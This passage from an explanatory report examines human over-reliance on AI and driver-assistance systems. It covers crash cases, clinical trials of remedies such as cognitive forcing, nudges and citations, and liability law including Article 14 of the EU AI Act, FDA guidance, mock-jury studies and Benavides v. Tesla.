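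It also blamed Uber for failing to guard against complacency. The company had cut the crew in each car from two people to one a few months earlier. A camera recorded the supervisor, but managers seldom reviewed the footage. The supervisor broke the company's rules by using a phone, but Uber had relied on one person to watch a car that usually needed no help.

### Drivers asleep

Some drivers appear to stop watching to the point of falling asleep. NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). In September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the US transport secretary about NBC's report. He asked whether NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had tested Tesla's safeguards on drivers who cover the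 cabin camera or hide their eyes with sunglasses or hats.

The videos show that the safeguards can fail, but not how often. Most sleeping drivers are probably never filmed, so 43 could be a tiny fraction of the real number. Some clips may be jokes, or show a car without the system on. The regulator's investigation of how Tesla's software handles poor visibility covers 3.2 million cars, but nobody outside Tesla knows how many hours their drivers spend asleep.

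The videos also leave out drivers who fall asleep in ordinary cars, because those cars soon run off the road. Automation could prevent a crash for someone who would have driven exhausted anyway, but it does harm if it leads tired people to set off or to stop fighting sleep. Researchers would need to know how often people fall asleep with and without the system, and what happens when they do, to separate these effects.

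### The Katy crash

A crash with a driver assistance system on may have causes other than complacency. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential road in Katy, Texas, and hit a house, killing Marta Avila, 76. The driver said the car had been in self-driving mode.

The NTSB reported in July that the system was on. But the car's data showed that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, as ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) reports. The car was travelling at over 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it hit the house. This suggests that the software wasn't to blame, as Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) concludes, though the NTSB had not yet determined the cause.

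The data don't show why the driver pressed the pedal. If the driver pressed the wrong one by mistake, that is a different problem from trusting the car too much, and better monitoring of the driver's eyes might not have prevented it. A count of crashes with the system on would still include this crash. In Tempe, investigators had video of the supervisor looking away, which is much stronger evidence of complacency than the system being on.

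### Does partial automation reduce crashes?

Insurance claims and crash records reflect the combined effect of better steering and worse attention, and so far they show little net benefit from partial automation. IIHS said in 2020 that adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, may improve safety beyond what collision warnings and automatic braking achieve. Neither field tests nor insurance claims showed a similar benefit from adding lane centring, which turns adaptive cruise control into a Level 2 system.

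In 2024, IIHS and the Highway Loss Data Institute reported on Nissan and BMW models and again found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. David Harkey, who runs both organisations, called it a convenience feature, like heated seats. The NTSB reached a similar view of hands-free systems in April 2026, according to Claims Journal.

These findings could mean that complacency cancels out the benefits of automation, or that the automation makes little difference either way. Most of the comparisons are between cars with the feature and cars without it, and many owners seldom switch it on. If drivers used it for 10% of their miles and it cut crashes by 30% on those miles, total crashes would fall by only about 3%. A decrease or increase that small would be hard to detect.

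The records also mostly cover older systems that work best on motorways, where serious crashes are already rare for the distance driven. A system that people use on every street could have a much larger effect, and the claims data for older cars can't show whether that effect would be good or bad.

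## Which changes to the workflow reduce over-reliance?

Some changes to the workflow make people follow wrong advice less often but can also make them reject more correct advice. Few trials report both effects. In the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the changes tested improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

### Making people think first

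Doctors already used checklists and diagnostic time-outs as forms of cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI. They argue that people rarely weigh each suggestion and instead form a general rule about when to follow the AI.

The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. In the ordinary designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

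| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse than if they had never seen the wrong advice. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on those questions from about 72% to 67%. At those rates, forcing would reduce overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about a fifth of the time, as most clinical systems are. A hospital might still accept that if the AI's errors were much more harmful than the extra errors people made.

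Participants found the forcing designs more complex and gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, when the AI was wrong, forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking but had no significant effect on the others. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later experiment with 373 people on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In that experiment, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who enjoy effortful thinking less.

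### Before or after the doctor's own answer?

The best clinical trial of when to show AI advice is by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and an hour to work on them with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's opinion first, while the other answered first, then pasted their answers into the AI and revised them. In both groups, the AI could also summarise where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

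Physicians who saw the AI before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI. Chance could explain the 3-point difference between the groups' final scores. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, or 92 seconds longer after the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions.

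These results don't rule out that answering first reduces over-reliance. The AI alone scored 87%, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice, so physicians had much more to gain from following it than from resisting it.

In the trial, asking the physician first had an unexpected drawback. The AI was often influenced by the physician's answers, even though it was instructed to ignore them, and an AI that repeats the physician's diagnoses is much less likely to catch a mistake. In a sample of cases, the AI's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the physician's 48% of the time when it had already received them, compared with 3% when it answered first.

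Software can avoid this by generating its assessment before it receives the doctor's answer and hiding that assessment until the doctor has decided. PRAIM's safety net worked similarly in routine breast screening.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer can still fail when the AI is wrong, as it did in the heart-sound trial. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if people answer before or after seeing the AI's answer, with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. But when physicians saw the AI's answer and a written explanation first, the share who were wrong every time the AI was wrong was 19 percentage points higher. This measure is rough because each physician saw only two or three wrong AI answers.

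### A warning beside the advice

A nudge leaves the doctor free to decide but draws attention to advice that may be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1 to 72 physicians with AI training, and planted serious errors in three of the cases.

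Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. For each case, they saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, both based on the average of ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). In an earlier trial by the same researchers, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points, so showing physicians this information may recover about half of the loss, although the two trials used different physicians and versions of ChatGPT.

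The published summary doesn't report separate results for right and wrong advice, and the difference could matter a great deal outside the laboratory. Suppose the nudge raised scores by 20 points when the advice was wrong and lowered them by 4.8 when it was right. The average gain would be 7.6 points if half of the cases had errors, but the average score would fall by about 3.6 points if only 5% did. If the same 7.6-point gain came entirely from cases with wrong advice, the nudge would still raise the average by about 0.8 points at the 5% error rate.

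Besides prompting people to think, the traffic light also gives them information from three more AI models. Those models may easily detect an error that a researcher has planted, but they are less likely to detect a natural error if they were trained on similar data and make the same mistake. A green light beside the wrong advice could then make doctors more confident in it.

### A reminder of who is responsible

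Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether telling doctors who is responsible changes how they use AI advice. They randomly assigned 105 physicians in China to four groups, then excluded nine who failed attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then revise their answers.

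| What the physicians were told about responsibility | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.2% |
| The physician has full responsibility | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers share it equally | 49.6% |
| A reminder when the physician and the AI disagreed | 71.7% |

The reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 points compared with the group that was told nothing (95% interval 4.3 to 20.7). Telling physicians at the start that they had full responsibility made almost no difference. This suggests timing matters, because the reminder came when the physician had a specific decision to reconsider.

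It is less clear whether the reminder reduced over-reliance. Liu and Wu don't separate cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong, and physicians who got the reminder changed their answers more often than those told nothing. The cases came from a medical licensing examination, on which GPT-5.2 was probably right most of the time, so the reminder may have helped mainly by getting physicians to accept good advice. The equal-responsibility group changed their answers about as often but did much worse, and the trial's results don't show why.

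Each group had only 24 physicians, and nobody faced any real liability. Liu and Wu also warn that people may start to ignore the reminders over time. If the two sides disagreed in 20% of cases, a doctor who handled 50 cases a day would see ten reminders a day. (How actual liability affects doctors is the subject of the next section.)

### Explanations

An explanation should help people see when the AI's reasoning is wrong, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Xu and colleagues tested this in the skin study described earlier (Nature Medicine, August 2026). Lay participants judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. They saw the AI's answer and confidence either alone or with a heat map, similar images or a language model's written explanation.

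| | AI's answer alone | With a written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when the AI was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |
| Average change, with the AI right 83% of the time | +4.8 points | +7.7 points |

The written explanation made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, so it raised average accuracy only because the AI was usually right. By these figures, the explanation would lower accuracy if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. That threshold would be higher if the AI's errors did more harm than its correct answers did good, which is probably true when the error is a missed melanoma.

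Xu and colleagues say the primary care physicians resisted wrong advice because of their expertise. But the physicians had the harder task of naming the condition, and working alone they named the right one first only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice couldn't lower their accuracy much. Adding a written explanation to the AI's answer didn't help them name the condition; it was associated with a smaller gain in accuracy than the answer alone (17.7 points against 25.8), though that difference could be due to chance. The explanation did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy.

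*AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A fluent paragraph about an irregular mole doesn't save a lay person that effort, because they still have to judge whether the border is irregular enough to matter.

### Evidence that people can check

Links to sources should make checking easier. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an AI that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, read the AI's answer to each one, judged whether its citations supported it, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

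Whether the physicians adopted the AI's answer depended strongly on what they thought of the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Citations were a useful clue to whether the AI was right. On questions that three physicians had rated, the AI was right 93% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation, and 66% of the time otherwise. But the physicians gave this clue too much weight. When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, they abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. When no citation seemed to support the AI, they resisted 23 wrong answers but also rejected 33 right ones, so following the AI in those cases would have given more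 correct answers.

The study doesn't show that the citations caused this, because no group saw the same answers without them. A physician who already finds an answer convincing may read its source less critically.

Another method, atomic fact-checking, breaks a recommendation into separate claims and links each to a guideline passage. In a 2026 randomised trial that OpenTrain AI summarises, 356 clinicians rated their trust in AI treatment recommendations. The share who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5% with fact-checking, a much larger increase than ordinary explanations produced.

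The trial measured trust, not appropriate reliance. To show that fact-checking helps, a trial would have to include wrong recommendations and find that clinicians followed them less often with fact-checking than without it, while still following the right ones. Chanda's results give some reason for caution, because a real source can be relevant to a claim without supporting it.

### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

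Reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, so a hospital could add some on purpose to the cases they review. Airports already do something similar, called threat image projection. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, then tells the screeners whether they caught the weapons.

Jeremy Wolfe's group, which ran the luggage experiment in the last section, tested ways to reduce these misses and reported the results in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). Several methods failed, but people missed fewer rare targets for a while after a short burst of searches with many targets and immediate feedback. They had become more willing to report a target, which also leads to more false alarms. The experiments didn't involve AI.

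A hospital could insert old mammograms with known cancers and have the software tag them as normal. A radiologist might read 6,000 normal-tagged mammograms in a year, of which roughly 1 in 6,000 would show cancer, as in PRAIM. Adding 60 planted cases would raise that rate to about 1 in 100 and take about 40 minutes of reading. That might not be enough, since people in the luggage experiment still missed 30% of tools when tools appeared at a rate of 1 in 100. Raising the cancer rate to 1 in 10 would take about 670 planted cases and seven hours of reading.

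A hospital can also use planted cases to measure a reviewer's catch rate, which it needs for the break-even calculation in the first section and can rarely get any other way. If a radiologist caught 48 of 60 planted cases, the catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 88%.

The hospital would have to remove each planted case before anyone acted on it. It would also have to tell radiologists which errors it had planted, or they might think the AI is much worse than it is and start rejecting its good advice.

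Showing people an aid's failures during training may have some of the same benefit. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to manage a simulated plant with a diagnostic aid. People who had seen the aid fail in training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though this did not eliminate complacency.

### Monitoring the AI centrally

Hospitals can also monitor whether an AI is getting worse, so that individual doctors don't have to. Suppose an AI's error rate rises from 4% to 10%. A doctor who sees 20 of its answers a week would go from about one error a week to two, which is easy to miss. A group of hospitals with 2,000 answers a week would go from 80 errors to 200, a far larger increase than chance would produce.

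That works only if the hospitals find out which answers were wrong, and in breast screening that can take two years. Schlicker and colleagues suggest watching for changes in how common a disease is and in the mix of patients, which a hospital can see sooner. Another early sign is a change in the share of cases the AI flags, like the rise in the GEMINI study.

Doctors' answers before they see the AI's advice are a much more useful warning that the AI is failing than a count of how often they overrule it, which may hardly change if they defer to the AI when it fails. Suppose doctors working alone are right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 90% of the time, their initial answers will differ from its answers in 30% of cases. If its accuracy falls to 50%, that figure will rise to 50%. A hospital could notice the change within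 a few hundred cases, even if every doctor went on to accept the AI's answer.

Asking doctors to answer before they see the AI's advice may be worthwhile even where it doesn't improve their final answers. Schlicker and colleagues say it may help doctors keep their skills. A hospital could also combine the doctor's answer with the AI's without showing the doctor what the AI said. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that this kind of combination improves accuracy.

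Central monitoring doesn't intervene in individual decisions, so it doesn't make doctors more likely to reject good advice, but it also can't protect a patient from an isolated error.

### Keeping drivers engaged

Earlier and stronger warnings can keep a driver's eyes on the road, but they may not prevent collisions. In the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, reminders kept drivers looking ahead with their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the car's limits prevented the collisions described earlier.

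In a much larger change, Tesla recalled about two million US cars in December 2023 to add more prominent alerts and stricter checks to Autopilot. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the changes were adequate, citing 20 crashes in updated cars. It also noted that drivers had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse that part. The crashes show that the update didn't solve the problem completely, but judging whether it helped would require knowing how far the cars were driven before and after it.

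Lockouts add a penalty to the warning by switching the partial automation off. They became rarer over the month-long Autopilot study, though drivers may have learned to avoid them without paying more attention. Lockouts probably don't make driving much less safe, since partial automation has shown little benefit in crash records. A drowsy driver may be an exception, because that person must then steer unaided.

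Cooperative steering keeps drivers involved by letting them steer together with the car. In some Level 2 cars, lane centring switches off when the driver turns the wheel, which discourages drivers from steering. IIHS gives lower ratings to systems that do this. In its first ratings of partial automation safeguards, in 2024, it rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

In *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?*, Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) tested shared steering with 32 people in a simulator. Continuous guidance through the wheel kept the car closer to the middle of the lane, but drivers briefly steered worse when the researchers switched it off without warning. Guidance that acted only when the car had drifted half a metre from the middle avoided that problem but gave less precise steering. The drivers were steering throughout,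 so the experiment doesn't show whether shared steering would keep someone watching the road over months of use.

The effect of training that only describes a system's limits seems to fade. Beggiato and Krems (2013) followed 51 people who used adaptive cruise control in a simulator over six weeks, and participants tended to forget the problems they had read about but never encountered. The effect of experience may last longer. In the Munich simulator study, drivers whose car had often prompted them to step in reacted sooner when it later failed without warning. A carmaker can't safely cause errors on purpose in traffic, but it could let new owners practise with failures in a simulator.

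### Which remedies avoid under-reliance?

| Remedy | Effect when the AI is wrong | Effect when the AI is right | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Mixed: helped lay people, but not doctors judging heart sounds | Probably slightly more right advice rejected | Photographs, recordings and written cases |
| Traffic-light nudge | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Written cases |
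| Reminder at disagreement | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Written cases |
| Written explanation | Lay people followed more wrong advice | Lay people followed more right advice | Photographs |
| Citations | Doctors resisted less when a citation seemed supportive | Doctors accepted more when a citation seemed supportive | Examination-style questions |
| Planted errors | Fewer misses in searches without AI | Probably more false alarms | Laboratory searches |

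None of these trials shows that a remedy reduces over-reliance among clinicians without raising under-reliance. The nudge and the reminder shown when doctor and AI disagree are the most promising, because both raised doctors' overall scores. Neither trial used real patients, and hospitals should see separate results for right and wrong advice before relying on either remedy. PRAIM's safety net has the best record in real care, though it is still unknown how many correct alerts radiologists rejected.

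Drivers who intervene unnecessarily usually do no harm, so carmakers can use stricter warnings and lockouts with less risk than hospitals take when they make doctors more sceptical of an AI. The evidence that these warnings and lockouts prevent crashes is still weak.

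## How do law and liability affect the decision to overrule an AI?

Clinicians are legally expected to be able to overrule an AI, but doing so can expose them to liability. In mock trials, jurors blamed a radiologist more for missing a brain bleed if an AI had found it. The law varies more for cars. A Florida jury divided the blame for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla, while the UK plans to free users from blame for how a self-driving car drives.

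### What the AI Act asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. It is addressed mainly to makers, who must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
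- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

Laws rarely name a psychological bias, as Article 14 does, but knowing about a bias is weak protection against it. Planted errors misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had taken a course on judging AI output. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. It requires two people to confirm a result only for some systems that identify people remotely, such as by face recognition. A hospital could therefore comply by using one radiologist where most European screening programmes now use two.

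These rules don't apply yet. The Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses that the Act lists, and a year later for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An amending law postponed both dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including triage of emergency patients, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. One reason for the delay is late technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

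### The FDA's independent-review test

In the US, whether the FDA regulates software depends partly on human review. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Another is that it doesn't analyse medical images. A program that analyses mammograms is therefore a device even if clinicians can review the basis for its results, but one that suggests treatments from a patient's records may not be.

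The FDA explains the test in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). It recommends that makers describe the intended patients, the inputs, how the software reaches its recommendations, and the data and studies behind it. The software should also show when patient information is missing. Software for urgent decisions generally fails the test, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

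In the 2022 version of the guidance, the FDA expected software to offer a list of options. Under the new version, it doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A single recommendation spares clinicians from reading pointless alternatives, but they may also be more likely to accept it without thinking. The FDA still regulates software that acts autonomously, as LaRocco and colleagues note, and has not cleared any for prescribing.

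Like Article 14, the test covers only what a clinician can do, so a maker could pass it by providing a clear explanation, even if busy doctors never open it.

### Mock trials of radiologists

Courts have decided very few malpractice cases involving AI, so researchers have studied how jurors might decide them. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues had more than 1,300 members of the public act as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what jurors learned about AI (reported in Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

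Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives most of the results for the brain bleed.

| AI's role in the case | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors saw how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but jurors were much harsher when the AI had been right. In the lung cancer case, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

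Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, including when the radiologist had disagreed with the AI. Bernstein thinks this is because people tend to assume AI is always right. A published error rate could therefore help a doctor in court as well as in the clinic, but most of the FDA's public summaries don't give one.

These percentages come from participants who judged short written descriptions, so they aren't a radiologist's chances of losing a real case. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and decide together. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, though lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

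The experiment also reflects a bias in which cases reach court. A patient whose radiologist rightly overrules a false alarm is not injured and does not sue. Jurors therefore hear about cases where a doctor was wrong to overrule an AI, and almost never about cases where overruling it spared a patient an unnecessary test.

### Reading the scan twice

The same team then tested whether the order of work affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI, then again with it.

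Among jurors told of a single reading, 75% (106 of 142) sided with the patient, compared with 53% (74 of 140) of those told of two. The difference is about 22 percentage points (95% interval roughly 11 to 33). The 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so reading twice may remove most of the extra blame. The researchers changed both the number of readings and their order, so we can't tell which one mattered to jurors.

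Having doctors answer before they see the AI's advice has a mixed record of preventing errors, as the last section described. If these results hold in court, doctors may still have a legal reason to answer first. But it takes time, and the radiologist in the story missed the bleed on both readings, so the patient was no better off.

### Choosing a treatment

In an earlier study of treatment decisions, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356. Each read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

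Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, not juries.

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
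|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Whichever dose the doctor gave, every group rated the doctor higher on average when the AI had recommended that dose. In 2020, the AI's agreement raised US adults' ratings by 1.22 points, while giving the standard dose raised them by only 0.68. In 2023, the AI's agreement raised ratings by 0.42 points. Tacconelli and colleagues present their results as a replication, and the pattern is the same, but the effect is about a third as large. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two survey companies may have recruited different kinds of people.

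Rejecting an AI's unusual advice and giving the standard dose gave doctors no clear legal advantage over accepting the advice, even though the standard dose is normal practice. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. The same results suggest that the law may discourage doctors from overruling AI, especially when it recommends standard care.

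Both experiments used a single story in which the patient was always harmed, and most average ratings were above the middle of the scale. The experiments show what makes a decision look more or less reasonable, but they don't measure how often a doctor would lose a lawsuit.

### How blame can change a decision

Suppose a radiologist doubts an AI's warning of a brain bleed. The radiologist assigns a loss of 1 to an unnecessary follow-up scan and 50 to a missed bleed, so it makes sense to order the scan if the chance of a bleed is above about 2%. In the mock trials, the AI's warning raised the share of jurors who sided with the patient from 56% to 73%, a relative increase of about 30%. If the loss of 50 came entirely from the fear of being sued, the same increase would raise it to 65 and lower the threshold to about 1.5%.

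The radiologist would then order scans they would otherwise have thought unnecessary, for patients with a 1.5% to 2% chance of a bleed. Between 50 and 65 such patients would need scans to find one bleed. The real change is probably smaller, because doctors also care about their patients and already order some tests to avoid being sued. No study here measured whether liability changes doctors' decisions in this way.

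Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, thinks doctors have a strong incentive not to overrule an AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, he says that if doctors wrongly disagree with an AI, "this will be used against you". Patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests, and everyone pays more for healthcare.

In diagnosis, this pressure mostly pushes doctors to follow the AI's alarms. When an AI calls a scan normal and the radiologist suspects a bleed, accepting the AI's answer offers little legal protection, since half of the jurors sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. Ordering another scan is safer for the radiologist, so fear of blame could increase false alarms without making doctors miss more disease. If doctors miss a cancer because the software marked nothing,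 automation bias and lack of time are more likely causes than fear of blame.

LaRocco and colleagues asked their 136 prescribers who was responsible when an AI's prescription caused a serious reaction. In all four versions of the scenario, the prescribers assigned more responsibility on average to the developer, regulator and health system than to the clinician and patient. They held the clinician more responsible when the AI had low confidence and sent the case to the clinician, who agreed with it, than when the AI had high confidence.

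In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI as intended and it harms a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The association also wants developers to carry insurance and disclose performance data, and hospitals to share responsibility if they require doctors to use a tool. The effect on doctors' reliance on AI would depend on the laws' wording. A law that protected doctors who followed an AI but not those who overruled it would make overruling even riskier.

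### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let Autopilot run on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged drivers to trust it too much.

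In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, and Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal.

The jury treated the driver's inattention as mainly his fault but partly a result of the car's design. The verdict gives makers a financial reason to monitor drivers more closely and to restrict where a system works. It doesn't reduce a driver's duty to watch the road, and the jury's division of blame doesn't bind later juries.

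### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before a crash happens. It lets the government authorise a car as self-driving if the car drives safely and legally without a person watching it. Each authorised car must have a company behind it, called an authorised self-driving entity, that answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, for example if it speeds or runs a red light.

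The user must still be fit to drive and take over when the car asks. A user who hasn't taken over by the end of a set period loses the immunity, so it matters a lot whether that period is long enough, as it does under the UN rules for Level 3. For injuries, an earlier law makes the car's insurer pay the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The Act would not have protected McGee, because Autopilot needs constant supervision and could not be authorised as self-driving. The driver of such a car remains responsible, but the Act makes it an offence to market the car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it drives itself.

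The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the system is not yet in place. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for its failures, even if the operator had little control. This protects the system and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

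One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the plane. Many accounts blamed the pilots. She points out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, and that they then had to take over at the most difficult moment.

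The Tempe crash fits her description in part. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for Elaine Herzberg's death. The supervisor pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The supervisor was at fault for not watching the road, but Uber had removed safeguards that might have compensated for the inattention.

Contracts can have a similar effect in medicine. Bettelheim describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved software for detecting heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't held liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A maker can therefore use human review to limit its liability, even if the reviewer had no realistic chance of catching the error.

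### Should the law rely on human oversight?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that most people can't do what these policies expect of them, since experiments show that people often can't judge an algorithm's advice or correct its errors. He also argues that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms seem safe to use and shifting responsibility to the people who oversee them.

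Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead.

He is too pessimistic about people's abilities in some clinical work. Very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment resisted nearly half of the wrong suggestions, and reviewers can be worth having even if they catch only a few serious errors. But his demand for evidence makes sense in medicine too. Testing reviewers with planted errors could provide it, but neither Article 14 nor the FDA's test requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

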